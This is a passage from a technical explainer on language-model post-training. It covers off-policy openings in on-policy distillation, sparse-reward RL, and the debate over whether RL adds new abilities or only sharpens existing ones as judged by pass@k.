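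Text the student didn't write can also enter the on-policy stage. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the student sometimes continues from an opening from a teacher's rollout or SFT data, and a teacher scores the continuation. The opening is off-policy but serves only as context, and the student doesn't have to reproduce the rest of the original response.

The same idea could help RL when successes are rare. Suppose a solution has four steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, so it completes all four once in 10,000 attempts on average. If a demonstration supplies the first three steps, the chance of success rises to 10%, and eight rollouts contain at least one success 57% of the time. The model would still have to learn the earlier steps, for example by training with fewer and fewer of them supplied.

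GLM-5's developers added responses written by human experts to their general RL stage because models that learn only from model-written text tend to become verbose and formulaic.

### Does RL add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose that before RL, a model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@64 is 99.9%. If RL raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@64 falls to about 50%.

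Ritter and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues as a leading case for the sharpening view, which predicts no improvement in pass@k at large k. The Qwen team's RL results fit that prediction, since RL raised their 8-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on AIME 2024 but left its pass@64 at 90.0%. On-policy distillation raised pass@64 from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025. Each gain is one question on a 30-question test, so these results are weak evidence that distillation adds abilities that RL can't.

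Ritter and colleagues found the opposite for RL. Both OAPL and GRPO improved pass@k on mathematics problems at every k from 1 to 256, and on one set of problems OAPL's lead over the starting model grew with k. They attribute OAPL's advantage over GRPO at large k partly to its higher entropy.

Some of the loss at large k may be forgetting during RL. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual prompts and found that models lost some solutions they could previously produce. Replaying successful rollouts from earlier in training preserved pass@k at large k better than standard GRPO did. Those rollouts are stale, so some off-policy data can protect abilities that strictly on-policy training would lose.

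The dispute also depends on how often a model must succeed before a researcher credits it with an ability. If RL raises a success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, pass@64 rises from 0.6% to 99.9%, which looks like a new ability. But given 50,000 attempts, the starting model would already have had a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, so the same change looks like sharpening. In practice, it is a new ability for a user who makes only a few attempts.
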